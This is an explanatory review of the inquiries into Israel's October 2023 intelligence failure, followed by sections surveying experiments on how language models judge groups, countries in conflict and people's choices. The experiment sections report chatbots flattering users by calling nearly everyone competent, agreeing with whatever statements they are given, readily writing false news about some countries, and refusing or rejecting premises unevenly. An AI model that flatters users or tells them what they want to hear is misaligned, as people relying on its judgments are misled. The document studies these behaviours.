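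The Turgeman committee found that the army had never properly investigated its handling of the invasion plan. Eyal Zamir, who had succeeded Halevi as chief of staff, therefore appointed Roni Numa, another retired major general, to lead a separate inquiry into it. The Jerusalem Post noted that Zamir had commanded Southern Command when intelligence first found the plan. Numa's panel had two months to report, but in July 2026 he said its work was still under way. He said that the army "did not understand Hamas" and had not realised that it didn't. According to Israel National News, he was also shocked that some units had thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic experts who knew the culture as well as the language.

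Hanauer and Connell compare October 2023 with the Yom Kippur War, which began when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had believed that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to support a large ground invasion, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, found that analysts had ample warning but explained it away because it did not fit this "concept". The analysts were largely right about Egypt's weakness, and their main error was about its intentions. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, knew his air force was weak, but he hoped to drag Israel into a costly war and force it to negotiate over the Sinai Peninsula, which he could do without defeating its army. Many Americans had made a similar mistake about Japan in 1941. In 2023 the accepted view was that Hamas was both unwilling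 and unable to attack, and both beliefs were false.

### Leaders, analysts and the prime minister's account

Hanauer and Connell blame leaders more than analysts. They say that many working-level analysts and sentries saw the attack coming and warned of it, but civilian leaders had moved attention and resources to Iran, the Lebanese group Hezbollah and the West Bank, and senior officers rejected reports that contradicted their beliefs. The study is useful on how the army's hierarchy stopped warnings, but it was based mostly on press reports and came out before any of the main inquiries. Later testimony that only two or three people in military intelligence insisted the plan was workable suggests that "many" is an overstatement. Several of the "leaders" who dismissed warnings were also intelligence officers whose job was to analyse them. Hanan Shai, a retired colonel and critic of the Turgeman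 report, would put even more of the blame on commanders, because he thinks it is their duty, not that of intelligence, to explain the situation.

The role of Benjamin Netanyahu, who was prime minister for most of the 15 years before the war, is harder to judge because the army's inquiries did not examine political leaders. In February 2026 he published a 55-page answer to questions from the State Comptroller, Israel's official auditor. He wrote that he had pressed for action against Hamas while the security chiefs assured him the group was deterred, and that nobody had told him about Jericho Wall.

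In *The Document Netanyahu Published Is Full of Lies and Distortions*, published that October shortly before an election, Bergman and Robovitch (2026) compared Netanyahu's answer with the original records. According to IsraelInfo's summary of their investigation, the 2018 document on the plan went into a folder of secret material meant for the prime minister. In November 2022, weeks before he returned to office, he also received a Southern Command document that mentioned the plan by name. The 2018 document's presence in the folder is evidence against his claim that officials kept the plan from him, although it doesn't prove that he read it.

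Some of the dispute concerns Hamas's intentions. Netanyahu quoted a 21 September 2023 assessment by Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, that Hamas was trying to avoid a military clash. Bergman and Robovitch found that he had left out the next part, which said that Hamas did not fear a clash if it thought one was necessary. They also report that in July 2023 Bar proposed killing a Hamas leader and that Netanyahu objected because this would start a round of fighting. Netanyahu's former military secretary said that the warnings had reached him, according to Walla's *Netanyahu's Former Military Secretary*. Netanyahu's office dismissed a later article by the same two journalists, *And Then Netanyahu Shouted* (2026), as "false claims". Most of the records are secret, so outsiders cannot easily check either side's quotations.

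In *A Direct Effect on Hamas's Decision* (2026), Bergman and Robovitch describe a paper that Netanyahu's staff wrote after the attack. It cites instructions to keep Hamas as an effective but restrained government in Gaza and to give up the aim of defeating it militarily. The staff acknowledged that such instructions had influenced how the army planned to fight. This policy makes wishful thinking a plausible explanation for why the army underestimated Hamas. A government that depends on Hamas to keep Gaza quiet has reason to hope that Hamas is content, and an army with no orders to defeat Hamas has less reason to find out how strong it has become. But the policy cannot be the full explanation, because V. and the head of the Devil's Advocate unit reached different conclusions under the same government.

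## Experiments on how language models rate the competence of social groups

Israeli leaders who saw Hamas as "a barefoot militia" judged its abilities partly by what sort of people they thought its fighters were. Psychologists have surveyed such judgments for decades, and researchers now give similar surveys to language models. Most of these researchers use the stereotype content model, published by Susan Fiske and three other psychologists in 2002. It holds that people judge a group by its warmth, meaning how friendly and trustworthy it seems, and its competence, meaning how able it seems to act on its aims. These dimensions roughly match intention and capability, since someone meeting strangers wants to know whether they intend harm and whether they are able to cause it.

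Americans in the original surveys saw elderly people as warm but not very competent, rich people as competent but cold, and homeless people as neither warm nor competent. Fiske and her colleagues argued that people infer a group's competence largely from its status. A low competence rating may therefore mostly reflect the group's poverty, which is a poor guide to what its members can do.

### Ratings and word lists

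In *STEREOMAP*, Jeoung, Ge and Diesner (2023) used the theory to test language models. They asked Google's Bard and two OpenAI models to rate groups such as nurses from 1 to 5 on traits such as friendliness, and to give keywords and reasons. All three models placed elderly people among the groups seen as more warm than competent, as Americans had in 2002. But the researchers had asked how American society views each group and told the models to leave out their own beliefs. A model that gave welfare recipients a low rating because many Americans look down on them would be answering correctly. The test therefore measures knowledge of stereotypes, which a model could have without applying it when someone asks for an assessment.

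Instead of using a rating scale, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, asked three models for 50 characteristics of each of 87 groups and used dictionaries to sort the answers by subject. Warmth and competence accounted for only about 54% of ChatGPT's answers. Covering about nine tenths of the models' answers took 14 subjects, including health, beliefs and appearance. The researchers also scored the words about ability from −1, if all of them implied low ability, to +1, if all implied high ability. Word lists written by people averaged 0.245. ChatGPT averaged 0.554 and another chatbot, Mixtral, averaged 0.666, but a version of Llama 3 without the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot averaged 0.226. That training may make chatbots flattering, although three models from different companies are not a controlled comparison.

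Word lists also show how often competence comes up in a group's stereotype, which ratings miss. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) separated this frequency from how favourable the stereotype is. ChatGPT's words about competence were equally favourable for engineers and musicians, but it produced many more of them for engineers. Across all the groups, the favourableness of these words explained only about 6% of the variation in how often they appeared. A model could therefore describe a group without using any unfavourable words and still leave out what the group is good at.

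For *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) asked 97 people and three models how society sees seven groups, such as men, lesbians and nonbinary people. People's average ratings ran from about 2 to 4 out of 5, while the models' ran from about 3 to 4. The models' ratings were more favorable partly because the researchers offered them only positive words, as the models generally refused to apply negative ones to a group. Yet the models ranked the groups on competence in much the same order as people did. When the models wrote longer texts, their descriptions of bisexual and nonbinary people were more negative and focused on hardship.

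These four studies are good evidence that models learn the order in which society ranks groups, but they are not evidence that the models' ratings are wrong. A model that rated every group one point too high would still rank them all correctly. None of the studies measured what members of the groups could actually do, and the human surveys cannot substitute for such a measurement because they also record opinion. All the models tested are now several generations old.

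### Flattering answers

Deas and McKeown (2025) report in *Artificial Impressions* that chatbots also judge individuals too favorably. They had three small models each write about 275,000 messages from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". They then showed each model its own messages and asked for its impression of the writer. If the model had written a message to sound incompetent, it should have described the writer as incompetent.

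When the prompt asked "What is your impression of me?", the models judged competence correctly only 52 to 57% of the time, little better than chance, and called nearly everyone warm and competent. Accuracy rose slightly, to between 60 and 65%, when the prompt asked about "the author of the following text", a third party rather than the person talking to the model. Versions without chatbot training did not all lean towards praise, which fits the pattern in the word lists.

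To avoid relying on the models' flattering answers, Deas and McKeown then fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, to the numbers a model computes while processing a message. The probes predicted which trait the message was meant to convey, and they were right about competence 75 to 85% of the time. The models had therefore encoded a difference between competent and incompetent writers that mostly didn't show in their answers. On 2,000 messages from real users, models also hedged more in their replies to writers whom the probes classed as less competent.

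The researchers also applied the probes to pairs of texts with the same content, one in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and one in the English of white Americans. The probes scored the African American versions as clearly less competent. This comes close to an actor-swap test, because only a cue to the writer's identity changes. But the models had filled their "incompetent" messages with slang and informal spelling, so the probes may partly have learned to detect informality, and the result is not a reliable measure of how much the models underrate Black users. A model that treats informal writers as less able would still put many Black users at a disadvantage.

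### From ratings to choices

Chatbots that avoid harsh ratings may still discriminate when they have to choose. Di, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, tested this on six recent models, three Chinese and three American, using China's 34 official provincial-level regions. Each model first rated its "default impression" of each region's residents on four warmth traits and four competence traits.

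Any two models ranked the regions similarly by competence, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models also tended to rate regions as less warm if they rated them as more competent. The correlation between competence and warmth ratings ranged from −0.56 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to −0.16 for GPT-5.4, and it was statistically significant for every model except GPT-5.4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, gave the people of Shanghai 4.5 for capability and 2.5 for friendliness. It gave the people of Xizang, the official Chinese name for Tibet, 2.0 for capability and 4.5 for friendliness.

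If this trade-off carried over to armed groups, models would tend to overrate hostile actors and underrate friendly ones. Provinces are weak evidence for that, since none of them is an enemy. The trade-off probably has more to do with wealth than hostility, because the models rated rich regions high on competence and slightly lower on warmth.

Di and colleagues then made the models choose between two people who differed only in their home region. The nine tasks included picking the student with more potential, the person more likely to be a lawyer and the more trustworthy person. The models compared each pair of regions twice, once in each order. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, one region won every comparison and another lost every one. Claude Sonnet 5 had rated the capability of people from Beijing at 4.0 and of people from Xizang at 2.8. When asked which of two students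 with identical records would do better at university, it always picked the student from Beijing over one from any other region, and it never picked the student from Xizang.

Forced choices can make a moderate opinion look like total discrimination. A model with a faint preference for one region will pick it every time if nothing else distinguishes the candidates. If a model followed a fixed ranking of the 34 regions, their win rates would be evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.30. No pattern of choices could produce a larger spread. Claude's figure was 0.30 in all three education tasks, so it must have followed something close to a fixed ranking. The choices show how Claude ordered the regions, but not how far apart it placed them.

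Ratings are still a poor guide to which models discriminate. Claude had the smallest average spread in its ratings, so an auditor who relied on ratings would have judged it the fairest, but it had one of the largest spreads in its choices. GLM-5.2 had the largest spread in its ratings and the smallest in its choices.

Unlike the surveys, the education tasks have a right answer. The prompts stated that the two students were identical in every relevant way, so an unbiased judge should pick each region about half the time. A model that rejects one region every time is making an unjustified choice. But it has to choose someone, and it may be breaking a tie rather than expressing a belief that one student is more able. Asking for each student's expected grade would have distinguished between these explanations.

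The job tasks have no such baseline. The model received only two people's regions and had to choose which person was more likely to be, for example, a university professor. Real differences between regional job markets are legitimate evidence for that choice, so an accurate judge would not split the answers evenly.

The choices also depended heavily on the task. DeepSeek picked the candidate from Xizang in 97% of comparisons for a place on an international exchange, 22% for success at university and none for a prestigious job. It had given Xizang the lowest capability rating of any region. It may have picked Xizang for the exchange because students there have fewer opportunities. If so, that choice was based on fairness, and reading it as a judgment of ability would wrongly suggest that DeepSeek rated Xizang highly.

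### Who gets the scarce resource

In *Who Gets Access?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. They had five models play a professor who could share a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV with only one of two people. One person came from the Global North, a loose term for the richer countries, and the other from the Global South. They tested 2,560 pairs of countries, in both orders, at four academic ranks.

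GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Claude chose the person from the Global South in 75 to 87% of comparisons. They picked people from some of the poorest countries, including Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda, nearly every time. Two small models that can run on a laptop chose the person from the Global South much less often, Llama 3.1 in 30% of comparisons and Gemma 3n in 15%. For 33 of the 80 countries in the Global South, Gemma picked the person from that country less than a tenth of the time.

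The large models seem to have responded to need. When the southern country was ten times richer, their odds of choosing its requester were nine to ten times lower. When the two countries had equal incomes, their preference for the South mostly disappeared, with Claude choosing the southern requester 48% of the time, Gemini 60% and GPT-4o 35%. Income had little effect on the small models, which chose the southern requester in only 11 to 13% of comparisons even when incomes were equal.

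The models' stated reasons fit this difference. Models explaining a choice of the South, mostly the large ones, cited limited resources and barriers to access, while those explaining a choice of the North, mostly the small ones, cited strong academic traditions and established networks. Each model gave its reason after making its choice, so the reasons may be rationalisations, but the income figures don't depend on them.

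The task was to hand out a resource, and a professor may give an article to the person who needs it most without thinking that person the most able. The choices therefore don't establish that large models respect poor countries or that small models look down on them. In the second half of the experiment, four people from the same country differed only in academic rank, and GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate over the postdoctoral researcher, the undergraduate and the tenured professor in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions. It would be unreasonable to infer from this that it rates PhD candidates as more competent than professors. Like other models, it often cited the importance of dissertation research in explaining its choices.

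The small models cited reputation and research strength, so their choices are closer to a competence judgment, but they are less reliable. Llama picked whichever person the prompt named first in 75% of cases. In the prompts about articles, it chose the southern requester 7–14% of the time when that person was named second and 71–87% when named first. Averaging over both orders removes most of this effect, and Llama still favoured the North. AlDahoul and colleagues could not tell whether size, training data or weaker safety training explains the difference between small and large models.

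The models also had to be forced to choose between people, because in a pilot study they approved every request when only one person asked. Claude refused to choose in 3.3% of the main comparisons, usually saying that a decision based on nationality alone would be discriminatory, but it made such decisions in nearly all the others.

### Obscure groups and groups with a bad name

Most of these experiments cannot show whether models rate unfamiliar groups as less competent than familiar groups with a poor reputation, because the researchers chose groups that most people know about. The 87 categories, for instance, stand out in American society. The Chinese provinces allow a better comparison, because some are small and remote.

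Henan is a populous province whose people received the models' lowest average trustworthiness rating of all 34 regions. Qinghai and Ningxia, provincial-level regions in the north-west, have much smaller populations and similar incomes per person. The table gives broadband subscriptions as a rough guide to how much each region contributes to the internet. The scores are from Di and colleagues, averaged over the six models.

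| | Henan | Qinghai | Ningxia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband subscriptions, 2024 | 44.0 million | 3.1 million | 3.9 million |
| Disposable income per person, 2024 | 31,552 yuan | 30,117 yuan | 33,355 yuan |
| Capability rating (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Comparisons won: success at university | 48% | 10% | 15% |
| Comparisons won: high-prestige job | 50% | 4% | 8% |
| Comparisons won: low-prestige job | 98% | 30% | 36% |
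| Comparisons won: trustworthiness | 14% | 30% | 20% |

The models trusted people from Henan less because of its bad reputation, but still rated them as more capable than people from the two obscure regions. The gap was half a point or less in the ratings but very large in the predictions of success at university, even though the students had identical records. At first sight, obscurity lowered the models' judgments of competence more than a bad reputation did.

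The job tasks suggest that contempt does not explain all of this. Qinghai lost most of its comparisons for prestigious jobs, but it also lost most of those for jobs such as cleaner and courier, which it would have won if the models had a low opinion of its people's abilities. This suggests that the models often picked the region that supplies more workers of every kind, which favours a populous province. They would then have misread the question, which concerned one person from each region.

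A region's size also seems to have affected its competence ratings. Across the 31 mainland regions, the ratings correlated more strongly with total economic output (0.81 on average) than with income per person (0.68). Total output depends partly on population. If the models had inferred ability from prosperity alone, income per person should have predicted the ratings better.

Three regions are too few to settle the matter, though. Qinghai and Ningxia have large ethnic minorities, so ethnic stereotypes could have lowered their scores. They also lie far from the rich coastal cities. Subscriptions are also a crude measure of familiarity. The city of Tianjin has only 7 million subscriptions but is rich and well known, and it won about three quarters of its comparisons for success at university. A small population evidently does little to lower the scores of such a place.

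AlDahoul and colleagues found that Gemma usually favoured the Global North. It chose half of the northern countries in at least 89% of their comparisons, but it chose Monaco in only 30%. The researchers suggest that size or perceived research capacity may have counted against small countries like Monaco. Gemma also chose Georgia 53% of the time, more than any other southern country except Singapore. In 40% of its explanations for choosing Georgia, it mentioned that the requester was close to the university. It had apparently often mistaken the country in the Caucasus for the American state, and being taken for an American helped the requester.

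## Experiments on how language models judge countries in conflict

Unlike most provinces and professions, countries can have reputations for hostility. Several teams have tested whether language models treat countries differently because of these reputations, usually by asking the models about votes, disputes or crimes. The meaning of the results depends on how each team defines bias.

### Inaccuracy and unequal treatment

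*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) separates two meanings of bias. The first is inaccuracy, the gap between how a country behaves and how a model describes it. The second is departure from an ideal, usually equal treatment. If a model predicts that people from developing countries have had less schooling than people from rich ones, and statistics confirm it, the prediction is unbiased in the first sense but does not treat the two groups equally.

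Most research on fairness is about equal treatment, because people generally think that employers and banks should not judge applicants by their group. Threat assessment is mainly about accuracy, because countries differ in what they want and what they can do. A model that estimated the same number of submarines for every state would treat them equally but be useless for assessing threats.

Accuracy is harder to test because it requires a baseline, the answer an unbiased judge would give. Choi and colleagues criticize earlier tests for lacking one. For example, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) showed that models' recommendations about military escalation vary by country, but did not establish how much they should vary.

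### Five tests on the UN Security Council

The Security Council has five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any of them can veto a resolution by voting against it. Choi and colleagues collected 722 records of resolutions, votes and meetings, and used them to test GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, Mistral Small and Qwen3-30B. None of these was among the strongest models of 2026, and a stronger model might know the voting records better.

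In the simulated vote, the model represents one permanent member and votes on a draft resolution that the Council did not adopt. The researchers score its vote against the country's real one. When representing Britain, for example, the model scores +1 for supporting a draft that Britain opposed and −1 for opposing a draft that Britain supported. Errors involving an abstention count for half a point, and a correct vote scores zero. The researchers add up the scores for 66 drafts, so a positive total means that the model was more supportive of the drafts overall than the country was.

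The false-veto test uses resolutions that the UN Security Council adopted, so no permanent member voted against them. The researchers tell the model that the resolution failed because of one veto and ask which country most likely cast it. Each model answered this question for about 650 resolutions.

| | Simulated votes: GPT-4o-mini | Simulated votes: other three models | False vetoes: GPT-4o-mini | False vetoes: other three models |
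|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | −30.0 | +4.0 to +9.2 | 11 | 36 to 119 |
| France | +17.2 | +13.5 to +19.0 | 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Russia | −30.0 | −4.8 to +1.8 | 240 | 351 to 584 |
| United Kingdom | +20.2 | +13.2 to +21.3 | 2 | 0 to 1 |
| United States | +16.0 | +21.0 to +24.5 | 394 | 22 to 209 |

All four models overestimated how supportive the three Western members would be. Only GPT-4o-mini greatly overestimated the hostility of China and Russia. The totals near zero for Russia don't show that the other models predicted its votes well, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Also, because a vote against is the most hostile position on the scale, models have more room to overestimate support from a country that often votes no.

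Choi and colleagues count every false veto as bias because no country vetoed the resolution. This fits poorly with their own definition of bias as inaccuracy. The model has been told that somebody vetoed the resolution, so a well-informed judge would name a country that often votes no. Their own scoring of the failed drafts gives Russia the worst record on five of the Council's eight functions and the United States the worst on the other three. The models mostly blamed these two countries. Even Mistral's 584 answers naming Russia could be reasonable, since forced choices exaggerate small differences.

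The researchers also write that all the models blamed Russia far more than any other country, but by their own figures GPT-4o-mini blamed the United States most.

Two other tests measure the model's opinions. In one, the model picks the more "uncooperative" or "irresponsible" of two members for each Council function. In the other, it ranks all five members on subjects such as terrorism and human rights. There is no true value for uncooperativeness, so the researchers built a substitute from votes on the failed drafts. A vote in favour scores 0.5, an abstention 0 and a vote against −1, with adjustments for which countries proposed the draft.

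On this measure, China has the best record on six of the seven subjects, and the United States comes fourth or fifth on all of them. The models nearly always ranked China lower than its record did, and the United States higher. A model that ranked the countries at random would have tended to do the same, because a country in first place can only move down and one in last place can only move up. The measure also counts opposition to a bad draft as uncooperative.

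The result for Russia is harder to dismiss. The published counts imply that every model ranked Russia as the most uncooperative member on at least seven of the eight functions. On two of these, arms regulation and the settlement of disputes, the United States had the most uncooperative voting record. The models seem to have ranked Russia by its general reputation even where its voting record was better than its reputation. An assessor who judged capability the same way might assume that an army with poor logistics also had poor missiles.

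In the fifth test, the models wrote neutral headlines about the failed drafts, and a program compared them with headlines written to favour or criticise each country. The neutral headlines were slightly closer to the critical ones for Russia and to the favourable ones for France.

Choi and colleagues repeated the simulated votes and the headline test with ten elected members, which serve two-year terms. The models portrayed most of these countries as slightly more supportive than they were, and did not sharply separate friends of the West from rivals. In all four models, the average error per draft was smaller for Mozambique and Gabon than for Japan, so the models were not obviously less accurate for less well-known countries. But neither Mozambique nor Gabon had voted against any of the drafts, which probably made their votes easier to predict.

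### The same scenario with the countries exchanged

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used an actor-swap test to check whether language models treat countries equally. In each of its 61 scenarios, one country commits a war crime, an act of aggression or another serious violation against a second country. Each model received every scenario twice, with only the attacker and victim swapped. It had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, defend the attacker or defend the victim.

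The researchers used 32 pairs of countries. Eight pairs, including Russia and Ukraine, had fought recently, and eight, such as China and the United States, were in political tension. The controls were eight pairs without recent conflicts, such as France and Germany, and eight fictional pairs, such as Estrygon and Barataria. A model has no history to draw on for fictional countries, so any difference in its answers about them is ordinary inconsistency.

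Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two answers on five dimensions:

- framing, or how loaded the language is
- severity, or how serious the harm seems
- argumentation, or how deep the reasoning goes
- normative reasoning, or whether the legal standards are the same
- attribution, or who gets the blame

Each dimension scores from 0 for no inconsistency to 3 for a significant one, so the maximum total is 15.

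All seven models scored higher for inconsistency on the rival countries than on the controls, with gaps ranging from 0.50 points for Gemma 4 to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. The gap was usually largest in framing, while differences in the depth of argument were common even for fictional countries. Comparing the models with their controls also changed which ones looked worst. GPT-OSS-20B scored higher than Qwen3.5-397B on the rival pairs (4.53 against 4.16), but it was nearly as inconsistent on the control pairs as on the rival pairs, so its gap was 0.78, compared with 1.73 for Qwen3.5-397B.

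Some of the disparity arose because models sometimes did the task for only one country in a pair. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario as false for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the rival pairs. Its score fell from 4.96 to 3.56 when the researchers left out pairs with refusals, and to 3.27 when they left out pairs with rejected premises. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score partly because it often refused both versions, which is unhelpful but treats the countries equally.

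Rejecting a premise could matter a great deal in a threat assessment. The Israeli officer who called V.'s warning a "completely imaginary scenario" also rejected a premise. A model might reject one because it thinks the country could not or would not carry out the attack, or because its developer trained it to avoid the subject. Abboud and colleagues did not separate these reasons. Both Qwen models were much more uneven on pairs that included China, which suggests that training to avoid the subject played a part. Telling the models to accept the hypothetical premise made them more even-handed.

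The judge's scores are reliable enough for comparing models but less so for single answers. Two people who scored a random sample of answers without seeing the judge's scores agreed with the judge fairly well, but they agreed with it much less on pairs chosen for being hard to judge. Hiding the countries' names from the judge made little difference.

Refusal rates differ less between countries in some other settings. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models for help with gaining power or taking it from others, and swapped the nationalities of the user and the target. When one side was the United States or its ally and the other was China or its ally, refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. Overall, the models were somewhat more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help Americans take it from others. This held for both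 American and Chinese models, so a bias toward the developer's country does not explain it. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found a different pattern for false news articles, which models wrote more readily about Pakistan, Iran and Nepal than about the United States.

### Whose version of history

In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave four models neutral descriptions of 109 historical events involving the United States, Britain, China or the Soviet Union. Each description came with the views of two of these countries. The model could choose either view, call both wrong or call both equally correct.

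In disputes between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American view 81% of the time and the Chinese view 19%. GigaChat, a Russian model, chose the American view 71% of the time. Qwen and Llama were more balanced, and each called the two views equally correct in about 40% of cases. The percentages are based on only 14 events, which each model judged three times.

The study has no reference baseline for which country's account of an event is more accurate, so a model that prefers the American account may be right. The researchers also swapped the country names on the two views, which might have shown whether the models were responding to the names or the arguments. Llama then called both views wrong 76% of the time, up from 5%, and GPT-4o-mini did so 43% of the time, up from 0%, probably because the views did not fit the countries they were attributed to. A test that swaps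 actors needs evidence that would be believable for either one.

Asking the models to be unbiased made little difference. Telling them to answer as a Chinese patriot made them choose the Chinese view at least 93% of the time. An analyst who asks a model to "think like Beijing" may therefore get a patriotic defense of China's position instead of an estimate of what Beijing believes.

### The language of the question

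A language model's estimate of a death toll can depend on the language of the question. In *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023) asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes, using Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli strikes and Turkish and Kurdish for Turkish strikes. The estimates were about 27% lower in the attacker's language, give or take 11 percentage points. At least one of two differing estimates must be wrong, but this result does not show which language gave the more accurate figure. GPT-3.5 is also a very old model. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that answers to basic factual questions depended mainly on the language of the question, although the pattern for military topics varied a lot.

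Models' opinions seem to shift too. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first corrected for models' habit of agreeing with whatever they are told. It asked them whether an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and then asked the reverse. A model that agrees with both statements has no position on Taiwan, so its two scores cancel. Mistral agreed with more statements than any other model but came out neutral. Qwen's answers changed with the wording as much as Mistral's, but still leaned clearly towards China.

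All 11 models leaned further towards China when questioned in Mandarin than in English, by an average of 0.84 points on a scale from −2 to +2. Questions in Portuguese moved the answers by only 0.12 points, so the shift in Mandarin is not mainly due to using a language other than English.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found a less consistent effect. They described incidents to seven models, such as one country shooting down another's stray aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Five of the seven judged China more favourably when asked in Chinese, which could easily be chance. The models were small, and judging an incident differs from judging policy, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict. Other work also finds that the effect depends on the model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 15 of 17 models, all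 except GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.2, were inconsistent between Chinese and English on Taiwan's sovereignty. Martorell and colleagues found that each model's answers differed greatly between languages, but that these differences mostly cancelled out across models.

Mehmetcik (2026), in *The Shibboleth Effect*, tested whether language changed how models behaved in a simulated crisis over an invented sea, based on disputes between Greece and Turkey. Six models played ten games in English and ten in Turkish. Llama 4 made more threats in Turkish, Gemini 3.1 Pro made far fewer, and GPT-4o showed no clear change. Each model had the same role in every game, with Llama standing in for Greece and Gemini for the United States, so the differences may come from the roles rather than the models.

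Bladon and Bent also compared each model with its version from before chatbot training. Six of the seven earlier versions had only weak preferences between countries. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had no clear preference about China before this training, but afterwards favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models moved in the direction expected from their developer's country, though often only slightly.

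If they are right, removing biased text from the training data would not be enough to make a model even-handed. They accept that the earlier versions may have preferences that multiple-choice questions do not reveal. Guey and colleagues think the shift in Mandarin comes from the Chinese text that models learn from. Both explanations could be true, but neither study shows where a model's beliefs about a country's competence come from.

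### The nearest evidence on capability

These tests all cover blame, cooperation, framing or what a country would choose to do, and none measures how models judge a country's capabilities. A model could rate a state as hostile and competent, or as hostile and inept, and get the same score.

No published study appears to have asked models to estimate countries' military or cyber capability and checked the answers against true values. The closest match is *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), which had four models score the power of the state in 12 countries and compared the scores with V-Dem, a large database of ratings of countries' political systems. V-Dem was almost certainly in the models' training data, so their scores may repeat its ratings rather than reflect independent judgment. A state's power over its own society is also a poor guide to how well its army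 fights.

On technical capability, *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026) compared models' scores for biotechnology papers with how often patents later cited them. The scores matched the citations much more closely for some countries' papers than for others'. But the comparison used correlations, which would not change if a model scored every Danish paper far too low by the same amount, so they do not show whether models underrate any country's science.

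Other research on scientific papers comes closer to showing a capability discount. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which GPT-4o mini gave identical manuscripts lower quality scores when they named a less prestigious institution. It also cites evidence that models' scores vary with the first author's country even when the model isn't told the country. This second finding is weaker because a paper's topic or style might reveal the country, or papers from some countries might be better.

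Models also know much less about some countries than about others. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, a much more recent model than most of those above, on questions about all 54 African countries. Its overall accuracy ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco. It correctly answered 95.8% of the questions on culture and 97.7% on politics, but only 26.0% on statistics such as birth rates and economic indicators. A model may therefore sound well informed about a country's politics and history while knowing few of the figures needed to estimate its strength. The percentages do not show whether the wrong answers were too high or too low.

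An older study, *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024), did look at the direction of errors. It asked models to rate places around the world on measures with known values. The models rated population density too low in Africa and India, rated infant mortality too low in South and South-East Asia, and made poor regions look more built-up than they are. The last two errors make the places concerned look better off, so the models were not simply rating poor regions worse. The models could give the populations of these places when asked, which suggests that a model may be able to give a figure and still not use it in a rating.

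## Experiments on how language models predict other people's choices

Experiments on language models have found a fairly close counterpart to mirror-imaging, in which an assessor expects others to reason as it does. Researchers asked models to predict choices that people had already made in gambles and games, so they could check the predictions against the real choices. The models often overestimated how rational people were, whereas most of the famous intelligence failures were underestimates. The evidence from games is more mixed than news reports suggested.

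### Gambles

Suppose a person can choose between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $12. The gamble's expected value, or average payoff, is $6. Many people dislike risk and would take the $5, but a forecaster who assumes that people always choose the higher expected value will predict that everyone gambles.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) used 9,831 problems of this kind, each answered by at least 15 people. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict what a person would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that had the higher expected value, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48.

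Step-by-step reasoning made the predictions more rational but not much more accurate. With it, the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's predictions and expected value rose from 0.41 to 0.93, while their correlation with people's choices rose only from 0.60 to 0.64.

The form of the question could explain part of this. A forecaster guessing one person's choice should always name the more popular option, even if only 60% of people choose it, so confident answers are not necessarily mistaken. But when Liu and colleagues asked what proportion of people would choose each option, the models leaned only slightly less towards expected value.

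Mirror-imaging could explain the error. When GPT-4o chose for itself after reasoning, its choices had a correlation of 0.90 with expected value, so its predictions of people's choices resembled its own choices. But it may instead have treated both tasks as arithmetic problems. It also did not predict that every actor would choose as it did. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys, it gave less rational answers, which were closer to people's actual choices.

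Larger models' own choices are not always more rational. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that reveal human biases. For example, most people prefer a sure gain of $500 to an even chance of winning $1,000. But if they are first given an extra $1,000 and must choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000, most gamble, even though the final outcomes are the same. On preference questions like this, larger or newer models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six such questions, and the older Claude 2 to one. On questions about beliefs, such as forecasting, the larger models became more rational. The questions are famous, so the models may have learned the usual human answers from their training text. If mirror-imaging caused the errors that Liu and colleagues found, a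 model whose own choices became more human should also predict people better. Bini and colleagues did not test this, because they studied only the models' own answers.

### Reading preferences from choices

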